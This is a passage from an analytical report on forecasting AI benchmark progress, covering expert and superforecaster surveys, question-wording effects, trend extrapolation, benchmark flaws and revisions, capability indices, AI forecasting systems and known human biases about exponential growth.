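The critics also thought the slow scenario was too demanding, because in it AI could already handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A panelist who expected less than that still had to predict votes for the same three options. The researchers replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some respondents thought the world had already reached the slow scenario. The second point supports part of the criticism, because it shows that people read the same description very differently. A benchmark question leaves less room for such differences, though LEAP excluded a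 question about students' use of AI from its analysis because so many people had misunderstood it.

### What it would mean to beat superforecasters

The second dispute is about ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark of how well AI systems predict real events. According to Epoch AI, it has two types of question. Market questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, and software generates dataset questions from databases of information such as stock prices. In its fifth wave, LEAP asked when an AI system would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In a February 2026 blog post, the institute called the superforecasters the most bullish group.

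Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that many of those who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. The superforecaster score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sports or finance, where access to data may matter more than judgement. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. The full report included these doubts, but the blog post did not explain them.

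Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and its complaint is somewhat overstated, since the post did say that people debated the milestone's significance. But it is right that an early date can reflect a low opinion of the benchmark as well as a high opinion of AI. A strong argument for collecting written reasons is that they can distinguish the two, whereas the medians can't.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the institute's researchers Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still found superforecasters modestly ahead of AI. In July 2026, the institute claimed that AI had reached parity with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the objection to the 2024 comparison and notes that the institute acknowledges its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

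*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasters with the current market price, which they are given on market questions. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test had scored worse than a program that simply copied that price would have. None had beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest.

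If the parity claim holds, AI matched the superforecaster score well before the earliest of the three medians. But LEAP's question requires AI to beat that score, and Good Judgment's objections would also apply to that result.

### Asking the same people again

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. Panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040, as they had nine months earlier, in mid-2025, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who took part in both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

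The institute compared the same people, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. Such a change could have affected the OECD's surveys. It could also have affected the AI Digest's results, because different people responded before and after the o3 announcement. Some of the difference between their forecasts may reflect who answered early and who waited, but the jump from about 10% to 50% on FrontierMath was surely due mostly to the announcement.

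Because the same people answered both waves, the survey also shows individual changes that the averages hide. Between the two waves, 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so the experts' modest average rise doesn't mean that everyone raised their estimate slightly.

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, mainly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts more. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 yet, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the superforecasters were catching up with better-informed people. Both groups may also have reacted to the same headlines.

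Over more waves, the revisions could help test the forecasts. If panelists use all the information they have, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Upward and downward revisions should roughly balance over time, so a panel that raises its forecasts wave after wave is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. One repetition is too few to show such a pattern, and the question LEAP repeated has no objective answer. Repeating a benchmark question would be more useful, because the institute could later score each person's successive forecasts against the same result and see how much accuracy improved as the date approached.

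## Surveys that ask when a level will be reached

Most of the surveys and contests above fix a date and ask for a score. Researchers can also fix a level of performance and ask for the date, such as the year AI will first beat the best human players of a certain game. This design still works after a test saturates, because the question can be about a level far beyond any existing test, and researchers can repeat it for decades.

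### The surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of such surveys began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. The survey covered 32 milestones. Some were games or tests with a clear winner, such as StarCraft, the World Series of Poker and the Putnam math competition. Others were everyday tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues showed each milestone to a random subset of respondents, sometimes only 24 people.

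They also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group answered a very similar question about when machines could take over every occupation.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey by a separate team. The table shows the year in which each group thought the chance would reach 50%.

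| Year of survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2019 question set an easier target, since machines had to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The predicted date was almost the same as in 2016, although an easier target should be reached sooner.

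The dates for 2024 come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It also says that 10% of the researchers contacted that year responded, down from 21% in 2016, and that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the relevant conferences. The answers date from December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published them.

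### Two wordings, two answers

Each respondent gives three points on a curve that shows how the probability that the level will be reached rises over time. Half of the respondents estimate the years in which this probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view would describe the same curve either way.

Timelines are about half as long when respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked for years as when they are given fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that fixed probabilities led to 57% shorter timelines.

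The effect is less consistent for the milestones. In 2016, respondents who supplied years gave AI an even chance of writing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who supplied probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. But in a sample of ten milestones from that survey, asking for probabilities by fixed years led to later forecasts for only five, the same forecasts for three, and earlier forecasts for two.

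Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they combined the answers to both. The 2023 survey's headline date of 2047 therefore combines the forecasts of one group that said about 2040 and another that said about 2057.

The difference between "all tasks" and "all occupations" is even larger, 56 to 104 years depending on the round. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents considered several specific jobs before answering the question about occupations, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Either of these differences in the questions may matter, but it's hard to see how they could account for most of such a large gap.

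The predicted date also depends on how the answers are combined. For AI writing a bestselling novel, published dates based on the 2016 survey include 2046, 2049 and 2059, presumably because the analysts summarised the answers in different ways. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that taking the median across respondents instead of the mean changed the group's curve a lot. He had very low confidence that using the median was an improvement.

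### From a curve of dates to one target year

An invented example shows how to turn dates into a forecast for a target year. In 2026, a group of experts predicts when AI will first score at least 70% on a test. They see a 10% chance that this will happen by 2028, a 50% chance by 2031 and a 90% chance by 2038. To find the probability for 2030, we can draw a straight line between the first two points, which gives 37%. Grace's team instead fits a smooth gamma curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. One gamma curve that passes fairly close to the points in this example is

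P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/3) × (1 + t/3),

where t is the number of years after 2026. For 2030, t is 4 and the probability is 38%.

This is an ordinary threshold forecast, which anyone can grade with a Brier score in 2030. But it doesn't give an expected score for that year. A 38% chance of reaching 70% is compatible with a median forecast of 68% or 45%. If the best system scores 55% in 2028, the experts' dates don't show whether AI is ahead of or behind their expectations. This is the main disadvantage of asking for dates if the aim is to compare forecasts with the next measurement.

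The dates do imply a score for one year. Because a record can't fall, a 50% chance of reaching 70% by 2031 means that the median forecast for the best score in 2031 is 70%. Asking about several levels would give median forecasts for other years too. If the experts also gave AI an 80% chance of reaching a score of 50% by 2030, a straight line between the two levels would put their median forecast for 2030 at about 64%.

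The converted probability also depends on the question's wording. If the experts had received the other wording and all their waiting times had doubled, as in the 2023 survey, the probability for 2030 would be 14% instead of 38%. The conversion can fail outright for experts who think something may never happen, since the gamma curve always approaches 100%, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An expert who sees a 30% chance of "never" can't honestly say when the probability will reach 90%, because it can't exceed 70%.

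Finally, the researchers' surveys ask when a milestone will be "feasible", meaning one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A level that is feasible in 2030 may not appear in any published result until 2031, and it may never appear if no lab is interested. The OECD's assumption of a year of preparation causes the same problem.

### How the 2016 milestones fared

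In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 forecasts with what had happened since. Measured against the dates by which the experts saw a 50% chance of success, AI was early on six milestones and late on six. Alexander concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". Of the milestones they had been 90% sure AI would reach by then, it missed only one, which was beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

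The count is less reliable than it looks. By the dates in Alexander's table, at least seven milestones were late. AI reached two of them a year after the predicted date and hadn't reached five others whose dates had passed. He also graded two milestones inconsistently, counting transcribing speech and constructing a video from a new angle as achieved in his table of the 2016 forecasts but not in his table of the 2022 forecasts. If neither had been achieved, the number of early milestones would drop from six to four.

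Counting early and late milestones in 2023 is also biased toward early ones, because a milestone predicted for 2026 could already have been reached early but couldn't yet be late. A fairer test uses only the 11 milestones with predicted dates up to 2023. AI had reached five of them, which is close to the half expected from 50% forecasts. But the largest errors may be among the milestones with distant dates. The experts' date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam was 2051, which looks far too late now that AI has achieved a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 dates will have passed, so grading the forecasts again then would be much more informative.

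Another reviewer had graded the same milestones in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32, while the experts' forecasts implied about nine, and he calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. The score worsened to 0.26 when he multiplied all the experts' waiting times by 1.5, and to 0.29 when he divided them by 1.5. This suggests that the forecasts weren't far too early or too late overall. But a forecaster who knew only that AI would reach 10 milestones, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The score is therefore little evidence that the experts knew which milestones would come first.

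### Why milestones are hard to grade

Readers disputed several of the second reviewer's decisions, and he reversed two of them. One was about StarCraft. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the very best, and the milestone required beating the best. Some readers thought the milestone should still count as met, because the developers had limited how fast AlphaStar could act and an unrestricted version would probably have won.

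Another dispute was about writing Python code for an algorithm such as quicksort, given only a description and some examples. Language models could write such code by 2021, but they had seen many copies of quicksort in training, so whether they met the condition depends on whether "given" includes the training data. The reviewers also disagreed about the history essay. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, exactly as predicted. The other reviewer didn't, because he had found teachers who gave ChatGPT's essays below-average marks.

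People disagree about benchmark questions too, but usually only about the test conditions, such as whether a system may use a calculator on MATH. With a milestone such as giving "good answers" to questions with no definite correct answer, graders first have to decide what counts as success. They also have to choose which people to compare the system with, because a transcription system may be better than a typical person and worse than a professional.

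The definition of "feasible" makes failures especially hard to grade, because a milestone can be feasible even if no one has publicly reached it. Perhaps AI hadn't beaten the best Angry Birds players because no leading lab had seriously tried. Graders who count only public results will therefore tend to date milestones later than the definition implies and judge experts who predicted early dates too harshly.

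### What the jumps between rounds mean

The 2022 forecasts did much worse than those from 2016. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the experts predicted and none later. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had reached some of these milestones before the survey. For example, an AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the experts in 2022 predicted AI wouldn't be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

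AI Impacts had kept such items so that the rounds would be comparable, and respondents may have assumed that anything on the list was still unsolved. But this can't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT reached a few months after the survey. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

Alexander suggests that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates for 27 of the 32 milestones moved later, and the median shift was three years. The shift would have been zero if experts had kept to their dates, and six years if they had given the same waiting times again. If Alexander is right, the 2016 respondents may have been partly lucky, because their usual waiting times happened to match the pace of progress.

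After ChatGPT's release, most of the forecast dates moved earlier. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for machines doing all tasks moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, after moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022.

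The 13-year shift is unlikely to be due to chance in who responded (p = 0.0001). AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but those from the new venues had similar opinions, so researchers' views really had changed. This doesn't show that the new date is more accurate, though, and the two dates can't both be good forecasts of the same event. The narrow error bars around each group's curve show only how precisely the survey measured average opinion at the time.

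Differences between respondents are another reason not to rely on a single round. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do all tasks in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. A modest change in the share of respondents from each region could therefore move the combined date by several years, even if nobody changed their mind.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the answers that the same 49 people gave in 2016 and 2019. The group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date for the full samples, analysed in the same way, moved only from 2058 to 2060. With so few people, the 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods recommends treating all these forecasts as rough estimates, which seems right for individual milestones as well as for distant dates.

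## Expert forecasts compared with extrapolated trends

Collecting expert forecasts takes money and several weeks, while anyone with a table of past scores can fit a curve and extend it to the target year in an afternoon. A survey is worth running only if experts know something that the curve leaves out. The most direct comparison so far covers three benchmarks in 2025. The curve was slightly more accurate on two, and the survey was much more accurate on the third.

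### From release date to benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the scores that AI agents would reach in January 2026. An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. The forecasts cover SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, three of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, which had closed a few weeks earlier.

The direct method is to plot a test's scores against the models' release dates, or against the computing power that went into training them, and extend the pattern. But agent tests were new, and few models had taken them. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also tried a route through overall capability, for which far more data existed:

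1. Extend the trend in overall capability to the target date.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that shows what score a model of any given capability gets on the test.
3. Read off the score for the capability expected on the target date.

They tried two measures of capability. One was the Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model rises when people prefer its answers to another model's. The other was the first principal component of several benchmark scores, the single weighted combination that captures most of the differences between models. They predicted from either date or computing power, and did so directly, through Elo or through the combined score, which gave them six methods to compare.

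They tested all six methods on past data from 38 language models on a public leaderboard, fitting each method to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. For the final forecasts, they used release date to predict Elo, then Elo to predict score. The check on past data gives limited support because the leaderboard consisted of question-and-answer tests, and a method that works on those may not work for agents.

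An invented example shows the arithmetic. The best model today has a rating of 1,300, and the top rating rises by 100 points a year. On some test, models rated 1,400 score 50%, and every 50 rating points change the log-odds of the score s by 1. After t years,

ln(s/(1 − s)) = (1,300 + 100t − 1,400)/50 = 2t − 2.

The best score is 12% today, 50% in a year, 88% in two years and 98% in three, so the two steps together extend a straight line in log-odds. Their advantage is that the yearly pace comes from all rated models, and only the link between rating and score depends on the few that were tested.

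The S-shape itself seems a reasonable choice. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares an S-curve with a more flexible curve on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and finds the two curves largely similar for leading models.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low preparation effort, meaning general-purpose agents with little tuning, and high preparation effort, meaning the best agents anyone builds. They warned that both might be too cautious because the method ignored recent gains from letting models use more computation on each answer.

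### Three benchmarks against the survey

The survey asked for the best score, so the high-effort forecast is the right one to compare with it.

| Benchmark | Extrapolation for January 2026 | Survey median | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (low), 87% (high) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% (low), 66% (high) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high-effort extrapolation was 6 points too high and the survey 7 points too high. (Another passage in the paper gives the low- and high-effort forecasts as 55% and 85%, which would make the high-effort forecast 4 points too high.) On Cybench, the extrapolation was 16 points too low and the survey 20 points too low. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right and the extrapolation was 0.40 too low. Comparing the survey with the low-effort forecasts instead would make the experts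 look much more accurate than the extrapolations, so it is important to choose the level of preparation effort before looking at the outcomes.

The forecasts and the extrapolated trends cover the same tests and dates, but their rules match only in part. The survey accepted only one attempt per problem on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, according to Epoch AI, the survey counted only "unguided" runs, in which the model gets no intermediate checkpoints. An extrapolated curve reflects the rules behind the scores it was fitted to, and published scores often come from a mixture of set-ups.

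The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. The survey's forecast would still be closer on the full set unless the model averaged below about 0.38 on the two missing tasks, which seems unlikely given its average of 1.13 on the other five. Fitting an S-curve to RE-Bench also requires assuming a ceiling, and the right value isn't obvious. The maximum scores listed in the survey's materials average 1.82, and some respondents predicted more than that.

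Three benchmarks over one year prove very little about which method is better. If the two methods were equally good and the tests independent, one or the other would win exactly two of the three tests 75% of the time and all three 25% of the time. The tests also aren't really independent, which weakens the evidence further.

The two methods also overlap, since some respondents extrapolated trends themselves. Some had also answered before OpenAI announced o3. Averaging the two forecasts wouldn't have helped on SWE-bench Verified or Cybench, because both erred in the same direction on each test. Overall, a group of interested volunteers and a simple curve seem to have done about equally well on two tests, and the volunteers did better on a third, where there was little data for fitting the curve.

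### Where curves fail and where judgement fails

Extrapolation should do best when a test has many past scores under the same rules and progress has kept a steady pace for years. In that case the experts know the trend too, and their adjustments to it are as likely to make the forecast worse as better. In the XPT, individual forecasters did no better than mechanical rules over all resolved questions.

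Scores on a new test are much harder to extrapolate when they are near zero. Suppose the best system solves one of 50 problems in the first year and two in the second. Extending the line in log-odds puts a score of 50% about four and a half years away. If the best system in the second year had solved three problems, the estimate would be under two and a half years, so one lucky guess can cut it almost in half. An expert who has read the problems has some other evidence to use.

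That evidence can mislead as well. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by December, and later wrote that even 75% hadn't been an unreasonable forecast, since models might soon solve most of the graduate-level problems. The best score in December was 40.7%. The reviewer said the forecast was wrong because the jump after o3 had made too strong an impression, and because the levels didn't cleanly separate what AI could and couldn't solve, partly since models can sometimes guess an answer by an informal argument.

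Expert judgement can also help when methods change. A curve fitted before developers adopt a new technique can't include its effect, but a researcher may know that the technique works. That knowledge isn't enough to predict how much the technique will add, as the overreaction to o3 shows. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023, which combined a list of likely improvements with a slowed-down trend, is the best example so far of using both judgement and extrapolation.

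People who extrapolate by eye can also go wrong when the pace changes. Many survey respondents assumed that AI companies' revenue would grow two- to threefold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from the correct starting figure of USD 6.4 billion would have given only USD 19.2 billion.

The third case is a test whose faults are known to keep the maximum score below 100%. A curve that rises towards 100% will predict scores above that maximum unless someone lowers the curve's limit by hand.

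Extrapolators also have to choose a curve shape, and past data may not show which one is right. An S-curve is only 10% below the exponential it started along when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits several curves to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and reports by far the smallest error for an S-shaped one.

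But that error was measured on the data used to fit the curve, so it tells us little about later years, and the paper notes that such forecasts can't generally be validated. It argues that the right choice of curve depends on whether there will be another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Predicting that requires judgement about research, so choosing a curve still requires an expert.

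### When the test changes before the forecast comes due

Expert forecasts and extrapolated trends both assume that the test will be the same in the target year as when the forecast was made. In 2026, that assumption failed for three of the most widely used measures.

OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Often the automatic checks required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. In other cases the checks tested for features nobody had asked for.

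That is 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, and both forecasts of almost 90% would have been out of reach from the start. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen material about them in training. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the problem descriptions or official solutions. The highest attainable score therefore depends partly on memorisation, and a forecaster would have had to guess how much models would memorise. Experts also had no agreed maximum to work with, since Epoch AI estimated the error rate at only 5–10%.

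Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores that haven't yet been resolved now face two problems. If other developers follow OpenAI and stop reporting scores, the published record may stop rising even as systems improve, which would make high forecasts look wrong. Continued memorisation would inflate the scores of developers that still report them. Naming an independent tester in the question reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, and it substantially upgraded its test set-up in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

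FrontierMath is still in use, but its problems have changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the errors affected 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator item, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

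The survey's median forecast of 40% almost exactly matched the official leaderboard score for 2025, which forecasters had been asked to predict. However, that score comes from the faulty version of the test. The same models would probably have scored higher on the corrected problems, so someone who predicted 50% may have judged their mathematical ability better.

Someone has to decide whether to score forecasts with later target years, such as the LEAP panel's 75% for 2030, on the version of the test the experts had in mind or the one people now run. Using the new version makes the target easier to reach. The organisers could estimate how much easier by running the same models on both versions, and publish the difference.

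Smaller corrections also matter when the test is short. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 50 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that, until January 2026, a grading fault denied five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 credit for one problem. A forecast resolved in December 2025 would have been judged against the wrong scores.

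METR's task-length measure has a different limitation. Its main version uses a 50% success rate rather than the 80% in LEAP's question. To measure a model well, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks that are too long for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

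Once a measure reaches such a limit, the result is only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". This shows that a forecast of eight hours was too low, but it can't distinguish a good forecast of 20 hours from a bad one of 200. The limit also makes it harder to tell whether the trend is an S-curve or an exponential, since the two differ most at the lengths METR can't yet measure. LEAP's question is less affected because it uses an 80% success rate, at which the lengths are much shorter.

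### Indices that combine many benchmarks

A long-range forecast needs a scale that outlasts any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their model assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve and σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer fits all the values of C, D and α at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents.

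Ho and colleagues gave their model no information about dates, yet the capabilities of the leading systems rose roughly in a straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A long, fairly steady series like this suits extrapolation. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of it as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho and colleagues also tested the line on past data. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's growth, probably because reasoning models appeared. They deliberately chose that start date as a hard case, so the small miss is encouraging. When they let the line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. A forecaster therefore has to choose between the average pace, which gives 1.65 units over three years, and the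 recent pace, which gives about 2.1. In simulated data with no acceleration, however, the method for finding bends still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

With an index, a forecast of overall capability can still resolve if a benchmark disappears. The index can also supply an estimated score for a test nobody runs any more, because Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at any index value. These estimates work badly for some tests, including SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues found that their model predicted too low a score on it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash, perhaps because Anthropic concentrates more on programming. Forecasts for new tests will also tend to be too low when nearly all models score close to zero, because the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of those tests.

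Researchers still disagree about whether one number can describe AI capability. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as between those in the same subject (0.79). *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a separate capability scale that correlates at 0.93 with Epoch AI's across 504 models, but adds that almost any competent measure would pass this check. Its data do not settle whether capability has one dimension or several. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions. On that view, straight trend lines and apparent accelerations both result partly from how the scale was built. The objection has less force if forecasters use the index only as an intermediate step in predicting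 a benchmark score, because the final forecast is then in units that anyone can check.

Indices also bring back the problem of changing rules. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and says it may revisit those points as it adds models and tests. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official figures at the end of the year, but the person who resolves the question may adjust the figures or declare the result ambiguous if their meaning has changed. This is sensible, but it means traders are also betting on that person's judgement.

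### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could eventually replace both expert forecasts and extrapolated trends. They can read every published score and write out their reasons, and asking one again next month costs very little. They now forecast nearly as well as skilled humans on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 AI forecasting bots and 297 scored questions, all of which resolved by May. A team of ten professional human forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.247). A year earlier, Metaculus had measured a human lead of 20 points. In another Metaculus tournament, the Metaculus Cup, an AI system came third behind two humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That contest has only about 50 questions, so luck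 plays a large part.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rests on similar evidence. The top system is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). A system also outranked them for the first time on questions from prediction markets, which the institute considers the better test of judgement. Good Judgment replies that some of those questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about looking up data. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should remove the need to compare today's systems with human forecasts from 2024.

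On ForecastBench in 2025, the best model was 0.020 Brier points behind the superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that trend and predicted parity in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the institute's claim holds up, the extrapolation was a few months too late but probably closer than the superforecasters' median of 2028, although they were predicting when a model would beat the human score, not match it.

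Nobody appears to have tested whether AI systems can predict benchmark scores several years ahead. The closest work is *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), which is about predicting models' scores from written descriptions of the tests, and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), which is about predicting experimental results. Either skill might help with a long-range forecast, but such a forecast also requires guessing what developers will invent in the meantime.

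Astral Codex Ten describes forecasting AI progress and forecasting far ahead as two separate open problems for AI systems that make forecasts, and a benchmark forecast for 2030 involves both. The blog reports that the leading AI systems and the leading human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog's author that asking a system to adopt the view of people who expect fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates without working out what that view implies.

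Forecasts made by AI models are hard to test on past scores, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 probably includes the scores from 2025. An older model trained without those scores could be tested fairly, but the result would only apply to a weaker forecaster. The alternative is to record forecasts from current AI models, experts and a fitted curve now, and compare them with the actual scores later.

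## Known biases, their causes and ways to reduce them

Several errors in the forecasts above resemble mistakes that psychologists have measured since the 1970s. Their subjects were mostly students and paid volunteers answering questions about number series, epidemics or general knowledge. The results show which way people tend to err, but not how far off an AI researcher will be on a given benchmark.

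### Growth that looks like a straight line

People tend to expect exponential growth to be linear. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 46%.

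*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) asked Swiss students how many infections a country would have after 30 days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the answers were too low. Students who knew that other people make this mistake still made it themselves. According to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a calculator can correct errors of arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how such growth works.

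A benchmark score that follows an S-curve grows almost exponentially while it is low, then slows as it nears its maximum. If the log-odds rise by 1 each year, a score of 2% becomes 5%, then 13%, 29% and 53%. A forecaster who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict about 15% after four years.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers) describes people's answers with a simple model in which they correctly multiply by the same factor at every step, but the factor is too small. The AI Digest survey's revenue forecasts fit this model, since many respondents expected revenue to multiply but chose too small a factor. However, participants in the experiments could work out the right factor from the numbers they were shown, while the 2024 revenue figures didn't show how fast sales would grow in 2025.

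People underestimate some rising series but not others. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots and found that they showed almost no bias for straight lines but consistently underestimated noisy exponential curves. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, cite evidence that people flatten steep trends and exaggerate shallow ones. Forecasters may therefore expect too much progress on a nearly saturated test, where the record rises slowly.

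### Starting from the last score

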